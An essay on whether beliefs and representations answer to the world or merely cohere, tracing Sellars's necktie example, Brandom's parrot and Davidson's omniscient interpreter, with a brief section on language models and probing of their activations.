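# Whether a System's Representations Answer to the World or Only Agree with One Another

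## What it means for a thought to answer to the world

A thought answers to the world when the things it is about determine whether it is correct. This relation, answerability, is easy to confuse with how well a thought fits with other thoughts. From the 1950s on, philosophers working in the United States (Wilfrid Sellars, Donald Davidson, John McDowell, John Haugeland and Daniel Dennett) disagreed about what answerability requires, and about how much of it a person's other beliefs, or other people, could supply. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have since met a version of the same problem, because a network can produce a lot of coherent text while it remains unclear what connects that text to its subject.

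A robbery example shows the difference between beliefs that answer to the world and beliefs that only agree with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists three beliefs about a man named John: he was at the crime scene during the robbery, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. No two of these beliefs logically imply the third, but each is more probable given the other two. The philosopher C. I. Lewis required this of a coherent set, so that P(A | R) > P(A) for any member A, where R is the rest of the set.

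Now suppose that John spent the evening at home, that the gun belongs to his brother, and that a bank clerk credited the money to the wrong account. The detective's three beliefs are then false, but they support one another as well as before. She could not discover her mistake by comparing them with one another. She would have to check something else, such as the gun's registration or the bank's records.

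### Being about something

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. In their encyclopedia entry *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) illustrate it with a belief about icebergs, which has this property, and an iceberg, which does not. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something, and has no special connection with intending to do something.

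Being about something differs from ordinary relations such as sitting next to someone. Nobody can sit next to a person who does not exist, but people once held beliefs about phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. And if Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is. So answering to the world cannot be a simple tie between a belief and an object, because the phlogiston chemists were wrong about the world even though there was no phlogiston.

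Dennett and Haugeland's entry first sets out the view that the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people with beliefs about him use the sentence to communicate about him. On this view, sentences, maps and books have derived intentionality, which something else with intentionality confers on them. Original intentionality is aboutness that nothing else confers. They then apply the distinction to computers. If a machine loaded with an encyclopedia answers typed questions, a naive user may take it for a person, but on this view it remains a tool, and its answers get their meaning from the people who use it. A chess program has states that represent the current position on the board, and a defender of the distinction will say that their intentionality is derived too.

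Dennett alone speaks in the later part of the text. He starts from a vending machine whose states mean whatever its users' purposes make them mean, and concludes that human minds have derived intentionality, as books and maps do. He calls this a persuasive theme and not really an argument. He counted Haugeland as an ally.

In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland said that most philosophers had tacitly assumed that only mental phenomena have original intentionality. He said he had introduced the distinction so that they could state this assumption and ask whether it was defensible. He kept the notion of original intentionality and argued that it presupposes an ability to take responsibility.

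Haugeland also held that to ask how anything can be about anything is ultimately to ask how people can be right or wrong about things, where this is "a difference that depends on those things themselves". His reason was that if intentional states could not fail, it would be empty to say that any of them succeeded. The detective's belief is about John's whereabouts only if John's whereabouts can make it false. Haugeland called the way objects bind judgements about them "beholdenness", and he developed the idea through the example of a chess player.

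McDowell made a similar demand. Rorty (1998), in *The Very Idea of Human Answerability to the World*, quotes his definition of a belief that things are a certain way as a stance that someone adopts correctly or incorrectly depending on whether they are that way. In a 1999 lecture, McDowell said that nobody can ask whether a thought amounts to knowledge until it has content that reality could bear out or fail to bear out (*Reason and Nature*, 2000). Rorty objected that McDowell had taken perceptual judgements as his model for all judgements. "This is red" may answer to the world, but it is harder to say what "We ought to love one another" answers to, or a theorem about infinite numbers. This is a fair worry about how far the idea extends, but it doesn't help the detective, because there is a fact about whether John was at the scene.

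### Cause, agreement and correctness

Suppose a cat crosses the garden and Joan comes to believe that a cat is there. The cat causes her belief. The belief agrees with her other beliefs about the garden, and with what her neighbour would say if asked. It is also correct, because a cat is there. These three relations usually occur together in ordinary life, which is why people confuse them.

Something can cause a sign without the sign being correct or incorrect about it. The clearest cases are the signs that the philosopher Paul Grice grouped under natural meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* gives his examples "Smoke means fire" and "Those spots mean measles". Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke cannot be mistaken about fire, although a person who sees the smoke can be.

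The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) shows why the crudest attempt to explain correctness in terms of causes fails. On this theory, a mental state represents cats if and only if the presence of a cat always causes it. Suppose a small fox causes Joan to believe that a cat is there. She is mistaken, but the theory implies that she is right, because foxes are now among the causes of her state and it must therefore represent "a cat or a small fox". The theory would reclassify any other error as correct in the same way. The philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of indication also does not allow false indication, since by definition a state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains and has probability one given the state and suitable background conditions.

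Dretske tried to repair the causal account by adding functions. A damaged gland can have the function of secreting a hormone it no longer secretes, because natural selection favoured such glands for secreting it. In the same way, a perceptual state might have the function of indicating cats even when a fox sets it off. Philosophers still argue over whether the repair works. Even if it does, Joan is wrong because her state falls short of a standard set by a history of selection or learning, not by the causal link.

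Agreement is no better as a substitute. John's case shows that one person's beliefs can all agree with one another and all be false, and adding people changes little. If the detective convinces a jury and the newspapers convince the town, many people will agree, but they will still be wrong because John was at home.

A thought can also be correct without being caused by what it is about or agreeing with other thoughts. Someone guesses that a sealed jar holds 212 coins. The coins did not cause the guess, none of the guesser's other beliefs support it, and nobody else has an opinion about the number. Whether the guess is right still depends only on how many coins the jar holds.

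### Two theories of coherence

Some philosophers hold that correctness is just agreement of the right sort. According to a coherence theory of truth, a proposition's truth consists in its coherence with a specified set of propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* contrasts this with the correspondence theory, on which objective features of the world generally make propositions true. A coherence theory of justification holds that a belief's coherence with other beliefs is what justifies a person in holding it. Someone can accept that and still think that only John's movements determine whether the belief about him is true. Modern coherence theorists typically defend only the theory of justification. The theory of truth may never have had many pure adherents. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, believe that none of the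 philosophers usually called coherence theorists of truth held it in its current form.

Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that a coherence theory of justification leads to a coherence theory of truth. He held that coherence is the test of truth. If truth were correspondence to objective facts, coherence could not test for it, since a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match the facts. He concluded that truth must be coherence. Nicholas Rescher replied that the argument works only if coherence is an infallible test, and a test can be good without being infallible.

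Bertrand Russell objected that the coherence theory of truth has no way to pick out the right set of propositions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with one set, just as "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with another. Coherence theorists reply that the set must be one that people believe, and nobody believes the set in which Austen hangs. This reply handles the Austen example but works less well for John's case, where people do believe the false story. Suppose John and the real robber both die without leaving any account of the robbery, and every belief that anyone still holds favours John's guilt. If the right set is what people now believe, it is then true that John was at the scene. A coherence theorist can accept this and complain that the objector has assumed the point in dispute, which is whether something can be true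 when what people believe counts against it. Perhaps so, but the conclusion is hard to accept, because it means the town can no longer be wrong about the robbery.

The coherence theory of justification avoids that problem but faces the isolation objection. If coherence depends only on how beliefs relate to one another, the objection goes, it is unclear why it should be a guide to anything outside them. For any coherent system of beliefs, one can conceive of another that is equally coherent but incompatible with it. Most influential coherence theorists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. This brings in something besides coherence, and Sellars, Davidson and McDowell disagreed about what experience could contribute.

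### Language models and probes

A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. The network passes numbers through layers of connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how, during training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, or weights, when the model makes mistakes. Given "Napoleon was exiled to", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If the training text continues with "Elba", the algorithm changes the weights to reduce −log P(Elba | the preceding words). At this stage, a mistake is a mismatch with the text, and where Napoleon actually went affects training only through what people wrote. Developers then train the model further to answer questions or carry out tasks, using human ratings or automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests.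 Some of the resulting systems are agents, which act with limited human oversight.

As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from these activations alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations **h** by learned weights **w**, adds a constant b, and predicts that the text has the property when **w**·**h** + b is above zero.

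High probe accuracy means that a researcher can decode the property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that it does not show that the model relies on that information. The probe may also have found a different property from the one its makers intended. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe identifies the grammatical category of words with 85 per cent accuracy, but it may be detecting which word is present and getting the category as a by-product. A complex probe may even memorise the labels in its training data, as *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

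Despite these problems, probes are still worth using with care. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a successful probe still reveals a correlation, and that the failure of every probe tried is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. But a successful probe alone shows only that the activations carry information for whoever reads them, roughly as smoke or spots do. It doesn't show whether the model can use them to get anything right or wrong.

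### Four questions to ask of any case

The same questions apply to the detective, to Joan and to a neural network:

1. What can go wrong? Joan's belief can be false. Smoke has no comparable way of failing.
2. What shows that it has gone wrong? The bank's records would expose the detective's mistake. If the records burn, she is just as mistaken and nothing shows it.
3. Is that check independent of the system's other states? A check places an independent constraint on a judgement when neither the judge's other judgements nor the community's opinion fixes its result. Rereading the case file fails this test. The bank's records do better, although a coherence theorist will point out that whatever the detective learns from them becomes one more of her beliefs. It does, but her earlier beliefs did not determine what she would find there.
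4. Does the system itself respond to the failure as a failure? Haugeland held that someone who didn't "give a damn" about conflicts between theory and observation could not be a scientist. A language model that has put Napoleon's exile on Malta will usually, when a user objects, produce an apology and the right island. People write that way when they have made a mistake, so the apology alone cannot settle whether the model has responded to an error or has continued the conversation as such conversations usually go.

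## Sellars's necktie shop: observation between cause and reason

The detective has to look at the bank's records to check them, so her check is only as reliable as her perception. Many philosophers had held that the senses supply a special kind of knowledge, which needs no support from other beliefs and supports all other knowledge of the world. If they were right, the isolation objection would have an easy answer, because each sensation would tie a belief to the world without help from other beliefs. Sellars called this idea the Myth of the Given in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, the text of three lectures he gave in London in March 1956. The philosopher Tyler Burge, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, judged the paper the most influential of its period.

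### The tie that looks green

The best-known part of the lectures is a story about a young necktie seller named John, who is not the John from the robbery. He learned colour words in the usual way, except that he has only ever looked at things in standard conditions, which for colours means something like daylight. Each evening he goes through his stock saying "This is red" or "That is green", and anyone present agrees.

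Then the shop gets electric light. A neighbour, Jim, comes in for a tie, and John offers him a green one. Jim takes John outside, where the tie is blue. John suggests that it was green in the shop and that electricity changes the colour of ties. Jim says this would be a strange kind of change. John protests that they both saw it was green. Jim replies that they can't have, because nobody can see what isn't so.

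Jim has not refuted the suggestion about electricity. It fits everything the two men saw, but it conflicts with the general belief that ties don't change colour when someone carries them through a door. So John's correction depends both on a fresh look at the tie, whose result his earlier beliefs did not determine, and on a background belief he uses to interpret what he sees.

Back in the shop, John feels an impulse to say "It is green", suppresses it, and says "It is blue". He infers the colour from what happened outside, and he has no way yet of reporting what he sees. Later he learns to say "It looks green, but take it outside and see."

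Sellars argued that the concept of looking green depends on the concept of being green. On the opposing view, John's new sentence reports a smaller fact that he has learned to notice, about how the tie appears to him, which he is less likely to get wrong. Someone who holds this view can then define a green thing as one that looks green to normal people in normal light.

Sellars began with the point that "green" has the same sense in "looks green" and "is green". When something looks green and we wonder whether it is green, we are wondering whether it has the colour it looks to have. He then compared three descriptions of a customer, Jones. "Jones sees that the tie is green" attributes to Jones's experience the claim that the tie is green, and also endorses that claim. "The tie looks green to Jones" attributes the same claim without endorsing it. "The tie merely looks green to Jones" attributes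 the claim and rejects it. Jones's experience may be the same in all three cases, and the descriptions differ in the speaker's attitude to the claim. So nobody can understand "looks green" without already understanding "is green", because the claim that the speaker declines to endorse is that the tie is green. John can safely say "The tie looks green" because it commits him to so little.

This account also explains how a tie can look red to someone without looking scarlet, crimson or any other particular shade. A claim that something is red need not specify the shade. Sellars compares this to believing that Cleopatra's Needle is tall without believing that it is any particular number of feet tall. If looking red instead meant having a red patch before the mind, the patch would presumably have some definite shade.

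Sellars accepted, as a necessary truth, that a thing is red if and only if it would look red to standard observers in standard conditions. But he denied that this defines "red". "Standard conditions" just means conditions in which things look what they are, so the definition would be circular.

His own view seems circular too. To have the concept of green, John must know in what light to judge colours, but it seems he could learn that only by noticing what colours things have. Sellars answered that people do not acquire such concepts one at a time. A child picks up many separate habits of response to objects in various circumstances, and these amount to a concept of green only once the child has a whole set of related concepts. He even wrote that, in an important sense, nobody has any concept of the observable properties of physical objects without having them all. Taken literally, that is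 too strong, since someone can have the concept of green without having the concept of mauve. But his argument requires only that the concept of green come with concepts of some other colours and some understanding of light and of looking.

### Why a sensation cannot justify a belief

Sellars's immediate opponents were sense-datum theorists, who held that a person who sees a red tie, or hallucinates one, is directly aware of a red item called a sense content. They usually treated this awareness as a form of knowledge. Sellars argued that their theory committed them to three claims that cannot all be true:

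A. If someone senses a red sense content, that person knows, without inferring it, that the content is red.

B. The ability to sense sense contents is unlearned.

C. The ability to know that something is of a certain kind is learned.

A and B together imply that a newborn baby knows that something is red before it has learned anything, which contradicts C. Giving up C would go against most empiricists' belief that classifying things takes learning. Giving up B would separate sense contents from the tickles, itches and afterimages that were supposed to be familiar examples. The remaining option is to give up A, in which case sensations may be necessary for knowledge, but having one isn't knowing anything.

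Sellars thought the theory had confused two reasonable ideas. The first is that people have sensations, which help explain how someone can seem to see a red triangle when none is there. The second is that people know some things without inferring them, as when someone sees that a tie is blue. But people can be wrong about what they see, and nothing they could inspect distinguishes those cases from the ones where they are right. Philosophers who wanted a firmer foundation noticed that it makes no sense to call a sensation mistaken. Sellars pointed out that it makes no sense to call one accurate either, because a sensation, like smoke, is not a claim.

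Later philosophers often put the argument as a dilemma. Suppose someone offers an experience as the foundation for the belief that the tie is green. If the experience is a bare sensation, nothing follows from it and nothing contradicts it, so it can't be a reason for the belief. If it is an awareness *that* the tie is green, it can be a reason, but only someone with the concept of green can have it, and having that concept requires a good deal of other knowledge. So no experience can justify a belief independently of other knowledge.

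This does not make every observation an inference. The detective sees the entry in the ledger without having to work out that it is there. Traditional empiricists assumed that knowledge gained without inference must also presuppose no other knowledge. Sellars rejected that assumption as part of the Myth of the Given, but he still held that people know things directly by looking. McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, therefore argues that Sellars's target was traditional empiricism, not empiricism in general.

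### Two conditions on an observation report

Sellars first considered a view on which a speaker who says "This is green" is like a thermometer. On this view, the words express knowledge if they come from a tendency to say them when, and only when, a green object is in view in standard conditions. This gives the report a kind of authority, since anyone who hears it can infer that something green is there.

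Sellars thought reliability was necessary but not sufficient. The speaker must also recognise the report's authority, which means knowing that her utterances of "This is green" are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions. A thermometer meets only the first condition. If someone leaves it in direct sun, it will overstate the air temperature, and it cannot treat that reading as suspect. John, by contrast, stops judging colours under the lamp once he has learned that his judgements go wrong there.

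The recognition condition rests on a view about what it is to call something knowledge. On this view, saying that Jones knows the tie is green places him in what Sellars called "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and can be asked to. The statement does not describe an inner event.

The condition seems to lead to a regress. Jones can know that his colour reports are reliable only if he has checked some of them. To check them he must have observed colours, and those observations counted as knowledge only if he already knew that his reports were reliable, and so on. Sellars replied that Jones must now know facts about his past successes but need not have known them at the time. As a small child, Jones said "green" in front of green things out of habit. He can now remember such occasions and cite them as evidence. The regress ends in this period of training, when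 nothing he said expressed knowledge.

This deals with the regress in time. It is less convincing about memory, because few adults remember learning their colours, and Jones's evidence is more likely to be that other people rarely correct him. Another difficulty has nothing to do with the past. Jones's belief in his own reliability rests on particular facts he has observed or remembers, and his observations count as knowledge only because he knows he is reliable. Each supports the other, but the case of John, the robbery suspect, showed that beliefs can support each other and still be wrong.

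Sellars accepted that general knowledge and observation reports rest on each other, though in different dimensions. He rejected the pictures of knowledge as an elephant standing on a tortoise and as a serpent with its tail in its mouth. On his view, inquiry is rational because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". But a novelist can also correct a plot one inconsistency at a time without making it true, so Sellars's answer is adequate only if something outside the body of beliefs helps to drive the corrections.

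### Into language, within it and out again

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954, revised 1963), Sellars described where language connects to the world outside it. He compared speaking a language to playing a game in which saying or thinking something is like occupying a position on the board.

A language-entry transition goes from the world to a position, as when a green tie is in view and John says "This is green." A move within the language goes from one position to another, as when he passes from "This is green" to "This is coloured", or from "The lamp is electric" to "The tie may not be the colour it looks." A language-departure transition goes from a position to an action, as when he says "I shall take it outside" and does so. Outside, he makes a new entry, "This is blue", and can make further moves from there. Sellars called entry and departure transitions because one end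 of each lies outside the game. The tie, for example, is not a position, so nobody infers anything from it.

The three kinds of step together make up a word's role. Sellars held that "'Rot' means red" does not describe a relation between a German word and the quality of redness. It tells an English speaker that "rot" does in German what "red" does in English. "'Und' means and" works in the same way, although the role of "and" lies wholly within the language and the role of "red" includes entries from red things. (A language model trained only on text would have to acquire the word without making such entries itself.)

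These steps are subject to rules, and a learner cannot begin by understanding a statement of the rules, because that would already require a language. But regular behaviour alone isn't rule-following, since lightning regularly comes before thunder without following a rule. Sellars's solution was that members of the community who already know the rules train learners to conform to the right patterns. Later, the learners can state the rules and criticise their own performance.

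### Brandom's parrot

Robert Brandom, a philosopher at Pittsburgh who developed Sellars's ideas, sharpened the contrast with the thermometer. He often introduces his views by asking how a parrot that reliably says "Raawk, that's red" in front of red things differs from a human reporter who makes the same noise in the same circumstances, a question Wanderer quotes in *Parrots*.

The parrot and the person have the same entry transition, so Brandom locates the difference in what the speaker can do next. A person who calls a tie red is prepared to say that it is coloured and that it is not green, can use the report as a reason for something else, and can respond when asked for a reason. Brandom describes an assertion as a commitment that the speaker undertakes and may or may not be entitled to, and conversation as a practice in which people keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements.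 The parrot undertakes no commitments. It responds to red things with a sound that resembles English, as reliably as iron rusts in water, but neither response is a classification.

Brandom disagreed with Sellars about the recognition condition. In one of his examples, an archaeologist can tell Toltec from Aztec potsherds at a glance but doesn't trust her eye and insists on checking under a microscope. Her colleagues have noticed over the years that her first impression is nearly always right. Brandom thinks they can credit her with knowledge based on that impression, since they know she is reliable even if she does not. His view improves on Sellars's because it doesn't require every observer to have a theory of her own reliability, which a four-year-old probably lacks. It still excludes the parrot, because the archaeologist understands what follows from calling a sherd Toltec and the parrot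 has no such understanding of what it says.

Critics object that Brandom makes too little of the ability to apply a word to things. Infants and animals can spot dogs before they can infer much about them, and it is natural to think this ability is part of having the concept. Brandom does require reliable responses for words like "red", but because the parrot has them too, they play no part in his explanation of what makes the human's report meaningful. The objection matters for answerability because a particular tie bears on what a speaker says only through the entry transitions, however many inferences he masters.

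### The robot and its tape

Sellars thought that language had another important relation to the world besides a word's role. He called it picturing and adapted the idea from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. In "Being and Being Known" (1960) he explained it using an "anthropoid robot of the future". Sachs (2021) quotes the passage at length in *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons*.

The robot emits high-frequency radiation, and the reflections project the structure of its surroundings and of its own body. It wanders about and records the results on a tape. It adds to the tape by induction and deduction from what it has recorded, and it guides its movements by applying built-in resolutions to the circumstances. Over time it becomes better adjusted to its environment. Suppose it passes a wall, then a door, then a staircase. The relations between marks on the tape will come to correspond to the relations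 between these things, and the robot will use the marks to find the door again, so the tape pictures the building.

The correspondence depends on how the robot makes and uses the tape, not on anyone's reading it. Sellars compared the tape to a gramophone record: nobody could understand why the grooves match the music without knowing how people make and play records. Sachs argues that the key to picturing is feedback, an idea from 1940s cybernetics, the study of self-regulating machines. Such a machine measures the difference between what it is doing and a target pattern, then uses that difference to adjust what it does next. Sachs notes that Sellars owned a copy of Norbert Wiener's founding book on cybernetics, and that most interpreters have neglected the connection. He also warns that the comparison with a record makes the match look too good, because animal senses lose information, as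 compressed music files do.

The robot has a causal counterpart of each of the three steps in the language game. Its surroundings alter the tape, parts of the tape alter other parts, and the tape moves the robot. But Sellars put quotation marks around its "observations", "inferences" and "conduct", and wrote that it finds things out only "if we permitted ourselves to talk about it in human terms". An engineer can report that the tape maps the building badly and that the robot therefore hits doors, without claiming that the robot *ought* not to have recorded a door there. That further claim belongs with what Sellars called signifying, the relation a word has to the world through its role in a practice with rules.

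Sellars's view may leave room for a machine that signifies. On Sachs's reading, picturing and signifying are two ways of thinking about cognition, not two kinds of it, so the same inner event in a person can do both. Sachs himself proposes that signifying arises when several systems of this sort coordinate their behaviour with one another, which suggests that the robot fails to signify partly because it is alone. Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, draw a related distinction between people and other animals. Only feedback from the environment corrects an animal's representations, but discussion can also correct a person's, as when Jim talked John out of his mistake about the tie.

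Picturing seems to be the outside influence that Sellars needed, since a map can fit a building badly however well its parts fit one another. But Koons and Sachs also take up the worry that calling a picture *correct* brings back the Given. If people could compare their beliefs with a picture and treat the match as a justification, the picture would have the role that sensations failed to fill. Sellars avoided this by making picturing a matter of fact, which scientists might describe from outside. But a match considered only as a matter of fact gives a speaker no reason to say one thing rather than another.

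### Is causal entry enough?

A blue tie in daylight causes John to say "This is blue". But Sellars argues that a cause cannot justify a claim unless it makes a claim itself. This raises the question of whether the tie constrains what John says in any way other than how a switch constrains a lamp.

One reply is that training makes the difference. The people around John taught him to say "blue" in front of blue things in daylight, so his reports can fail to meet a standard. But the people who accept his reports also set that standard. In a town that has only had electric light, everyone might call the tie green. It isn't clear whether the townspeople would be wrong about the tie or would merely be using "green" for a different property. If they would be wrong, something besides their training must make them so.

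Sellars also wrote that the object perceived evokes the perceiver's claim or wrings it from him, which makes seeing sound like more than a trained reflex. He later gave sensations a larger part. As an essay in the journal Glass Bead explains, he postulated sense impressions without conceptual content to explain how something non-conceptual guides what people perceptually take to be there. But the old dilemma applies to this guidance too. If it is only causal, it does not give John a reason to say "blue", and if it does give him a reason, it seems to be the Given again. McDowell concluded that experience itself must be able to supply reasons, while Davidson held that the senses supply only causes and looked to the coherence of beliefs for justification.

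## Davidson's omniscient interpreter: can coherence guarantee truth?

Davidson agreed with Sellars that a sensation cannot justify a belief. "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", a 1981 lecture published in 1983, argues that most of anyone's beliefs must be true anyway. The lecture drew so much criticism that Davidson (2001) reprinted it unchanged in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, although he wrote there that he would like to rewrite it more than any of his other papers.

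Davidson thought that whether a sentence is true depends on what its words mean and on how the world is arranged, so he did not hold that truth consists in coherence. He claimed only that there is a presumption in favour of a belief that coheres with a large body of others, and such a belief can still be false. The detective may therefore be wrong about John's whereabouts, his gun and his money, but on Davidson's view she could not also be wrong about most of what she believes about people, guns and banks.

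### Only beliefs justify beliefs

Davidson agreed with Sellars because, he argued, a man who has the sensation of seeing a green light flash can use it as evidence only if he is aware of having it, and that awareness is another belief. He concluded that a sensation causes a belief without justifying it, and that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief".

Davidson made a similar point against his teacher, W. V. Quine. Quine tied the meaning of an observation sentence to the patterns of stimulation at the sense organs that would lead a speaker to accept it. Davidson objected that those patterns could stay the same while the outside world was very different, so on Quine's account a speaker could be wrong about nearly everything. Davidson instead tied meaning to the outside objects and events.

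But if only beliefs support beliefs, why couldn't all of a person's beliefs cohere and still be false? Davidson thought it useless to look for more evidence, since any evidence would be one more belief. Instead, he examined how we find out what another person believes.

### Interpreting a stranger

Radical interpretation is working out what a speaker means and believes without a dictionary, a translator or any earlier knowledge of the language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and what is going on around him when he accepts them. But whether he accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes. The interpreter starts out knowing neither, though she could work out either one if she knew the other.

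In one of Davidson's examples, a speaker says "ratón" whenever he is facing a nearby mouse in good light, and does so less reliably in poor light. A competent interpreter will assume that he is right, and take him to mean and believe that a mouse is there. She could instead suppose that "ratón" means "elephant" and that he mistakes every mouse for an elephant, but if she allowed such guesses, almost any translation would fit what he says. Davidson followed Quine in calling her assumption the principle of charity, which tells an interpreter to find a speaker consistent and correct wherever she plausibly can. He regarded this as a condition of understanding anyone, rather than as generosity toward the speaker.

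Charity allows the interpreter to find the speaker mistaken. If the speaker says "ratón" when he sees a well-made mechanical mouse, either his word covers mechanical mice or he is wrong. The interpreter can show him the mechanism and see how he responds. She chooses the explanation that makes better sense of everything else he says and does.

Davidson's argument then runs as follows:

1. Only a belief can be a reason for a belief, so nobody can check all her beliefs at once against something else.
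2. An interpreter can understand a speaker only by finding him largely consistent and largely right about plain matters.
3. In the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever usually causes it.
4. So most of anyone's beliefs about plain matters are true, and there is a presumption in favour of any belief that coheres with the rest.

Davidson added that a person who wonders whether her beliefs are true must already know what a belief is. She can therefore go through this reasoning herself, without an interpreter.

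Davidson assumed that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker believes. He needed this assumption to get from what an interpreter must find to what is actually the case. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne attributes a view of this kind to both Davidson and Dennett and calls it a bold conjecture. Someone who thinks that people could have beliefs no interpreter would ever discover can reject the argument at this step.

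### The interpreter who knows everything

Even if we accept that assumption, the interpreter judges the speaker by her own standards, which could be wrong. Ward (1989), in *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument*, reports Jonathan Bennett's objection that an interpreter whose own beliefs were mostly false might understand a speaker perfectly well by agreeing with him. Colin McGinn made the related point that a belief may get its content from its place among other beliefs even if none of those other beliefs is true.

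Davidson answered this question in 1977, and again in the coherence paper, by imagining an interpreter who is omniscient about the world and about what would cause the speaker to accept any sentence. She uses the same method as everyone else, so she must find the speaker mostly right by her standards. Since her standards are correct, the speaker is mostly right.

Foley and Fumerton (1985), in *Davidson's theism?*, replied that Davidson's method shows only that if an omniscient interpreter interprets Jones, then most of Jones's beliefs are true. To conclude that most of Jones's beliefs are true, Davidson also needs the premise that an omniscient interpreter does interpret Jones, and he had not shown that any such interpreter exists.

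*On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* (2009) defends Davidson against the charge that he assumed such an interpreter exists, and argues that his case is more persuasive than its critics allow. Perhaps the interpreter need only be possible, if she could join Jones's situation without altering his beliefs or the facts around him. If Jones would be mostly right with her there, he is mostly right without her. But a sceptic will say that if Jones is deceived, an omniscient visitor would find him mostly wrong or fail to understand him, so Davidson needs another reason to rule this out.

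Ward reverses Davidson's argument by having us interpret the omniscient being. He argues that if we can conceive of a speaker with only true beliefs, we must be able in principle to interpret her, and so we must share most of our beliefs with her. A sceptic can answer that we can describe such a speaker without being able to understand her. Ward replies that she could speak the sceptic's own language, but it remains in dispute whether she could do so while rejecting most of what the sceptic believes.

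In 1999 Davidson withdrew the omniscient interpreter argument and said he could make his case better without it. Register (2006) quotes the withdrawal in *Donald Davidson and Moral Realism* and thinks the argument fails because none of its premises is about the causes of beliefs. That seems right, because an interpreter who only looks for agreement cannot connect a speaker's beliefs with his surroundings, however much she knows. The connection comes from the claim that beliefs are about their usual causes.

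### Fairy stories and observation reports

Davidson used the same claim to answer the isolation objection, that incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent. Moritz Schlick and Otto Neurath, both members of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, argued about this in the 1930s. Neurath denied that anyone can compare a statement with reality. Schlick replied that coherence alone would then make "arbitrary fairy stories" as true as a historical report.

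Neurath imagined a machine into which scientists put observation reports such as "A sees a black raven at time t". When two reports contradict each other, a bell rings and someone has to remove something. He thought it made no difference whose reports went in. In an essay on this dispute, Davidson points out that if the machine takes any sentence of the right form, each report will go in along with its negation, and endless consistent systems can come out. If it takes only sentences that somebody believes, it matters a great deal whose beliefs they are. People do not choose most of their beliefs, and their teachers trained them to accept "There is a raven" when a raven was in view, which is not how anyone came to accept a fairy story.

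Laurence BonJour tried to meet the objection without saying that causes fix what beliefs are about. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), he required a coherent system to include observational input. This input consists of "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which come to a person without inference, like the detective's belief about the ledger entry. BonJour held that a system can justify beliefs about the world only if it includes the belief that a reasonable variety of these spontaneous beliefs are reliable. If a system stays coherent for years as the person keeps acquiring such beliefs, he argued, the best explanation is that it is roughly true.

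This deals with a story that somebody makes up. It works less well against a story whose narrator reports a steady supply of spontaneous observations, because on a coherence theory the narrator's only assurance that they were spontaneous would be another belief. BonJour also had to assume that a person knows roughly what her own beliefs are, and coherence cannot justify that knowledge without presupposing it. By the end of the 1990s he had given up coherentism. He came to hold that a person's awareness of her own conscious experience can justify beliefs about that experience, which is close to what Sellars had attacked as the Given.

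In "Afterthoughts" (1987), Davidson gave up the label "coherence theory" but kept the view. He wrote that coherence is only consistency, and that anyone's beliefs are bound to be largely consistent, because an interpreter could not identify a state as a particular belief if it conflicted with nearly everything else the person believed. He regretted the word "theory" as well. The thesis he cared about was that belief is by nature mostly true. In 1983 he had agreed to stop calling his position a coherence or a correspondence theory if Rorty gave up the pragmatist theory of truth, and Rorty did. Davidson also conceded that he had not set out to refute the sceptic. He had described how communication works, and he thought that anyone who accepted the description could tell the sceptic to get lost.

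### Which cause?

If beliefs are about their usual causes, we have to specify which causes. When a person looks at a cow and thinks "There's a cow", the causes include the cow's ancestors, the cow, the light it reflects, and activity in the person's retina and brain. All of these regularly precede the thought, so regularity alone does not establish that the thought is about the cow.

Davidson thought that a second person was needed, and called this arrangement triangulation. Suppose a child makes a sound when a cow is in view. The teacher sees the cow too, finds the sound similar to the one the child made last time, and rewards it. Each of them is responding both to the cow and to the other. If we trace the causes of the child's and the teacher's responses back into the world, the two lines meet at the cow. They do not meet in the child's retina, because the teacher is not responding to that.

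Davidson also used triangulation to explain how anyone gets the idea of being wrong. Once the child expects a cow whenever the teacher says "cow", that expectation will sometimes fail. Davidson held that a creature that had never compared its reactions with anyone else's would have no use for the distinction between how things are and how it takes them to be. He did not conclude that agreement makes a statement true, and he allowed that other people may be the ones who are mistaken. He also thought that triangulation was not sufficient for thought. Some monkeys give different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and other monkeys respond suitably without seeing the threat. Davidson denied that these monkeys have beliefs, because they have no language in which to communicate whole propositions.

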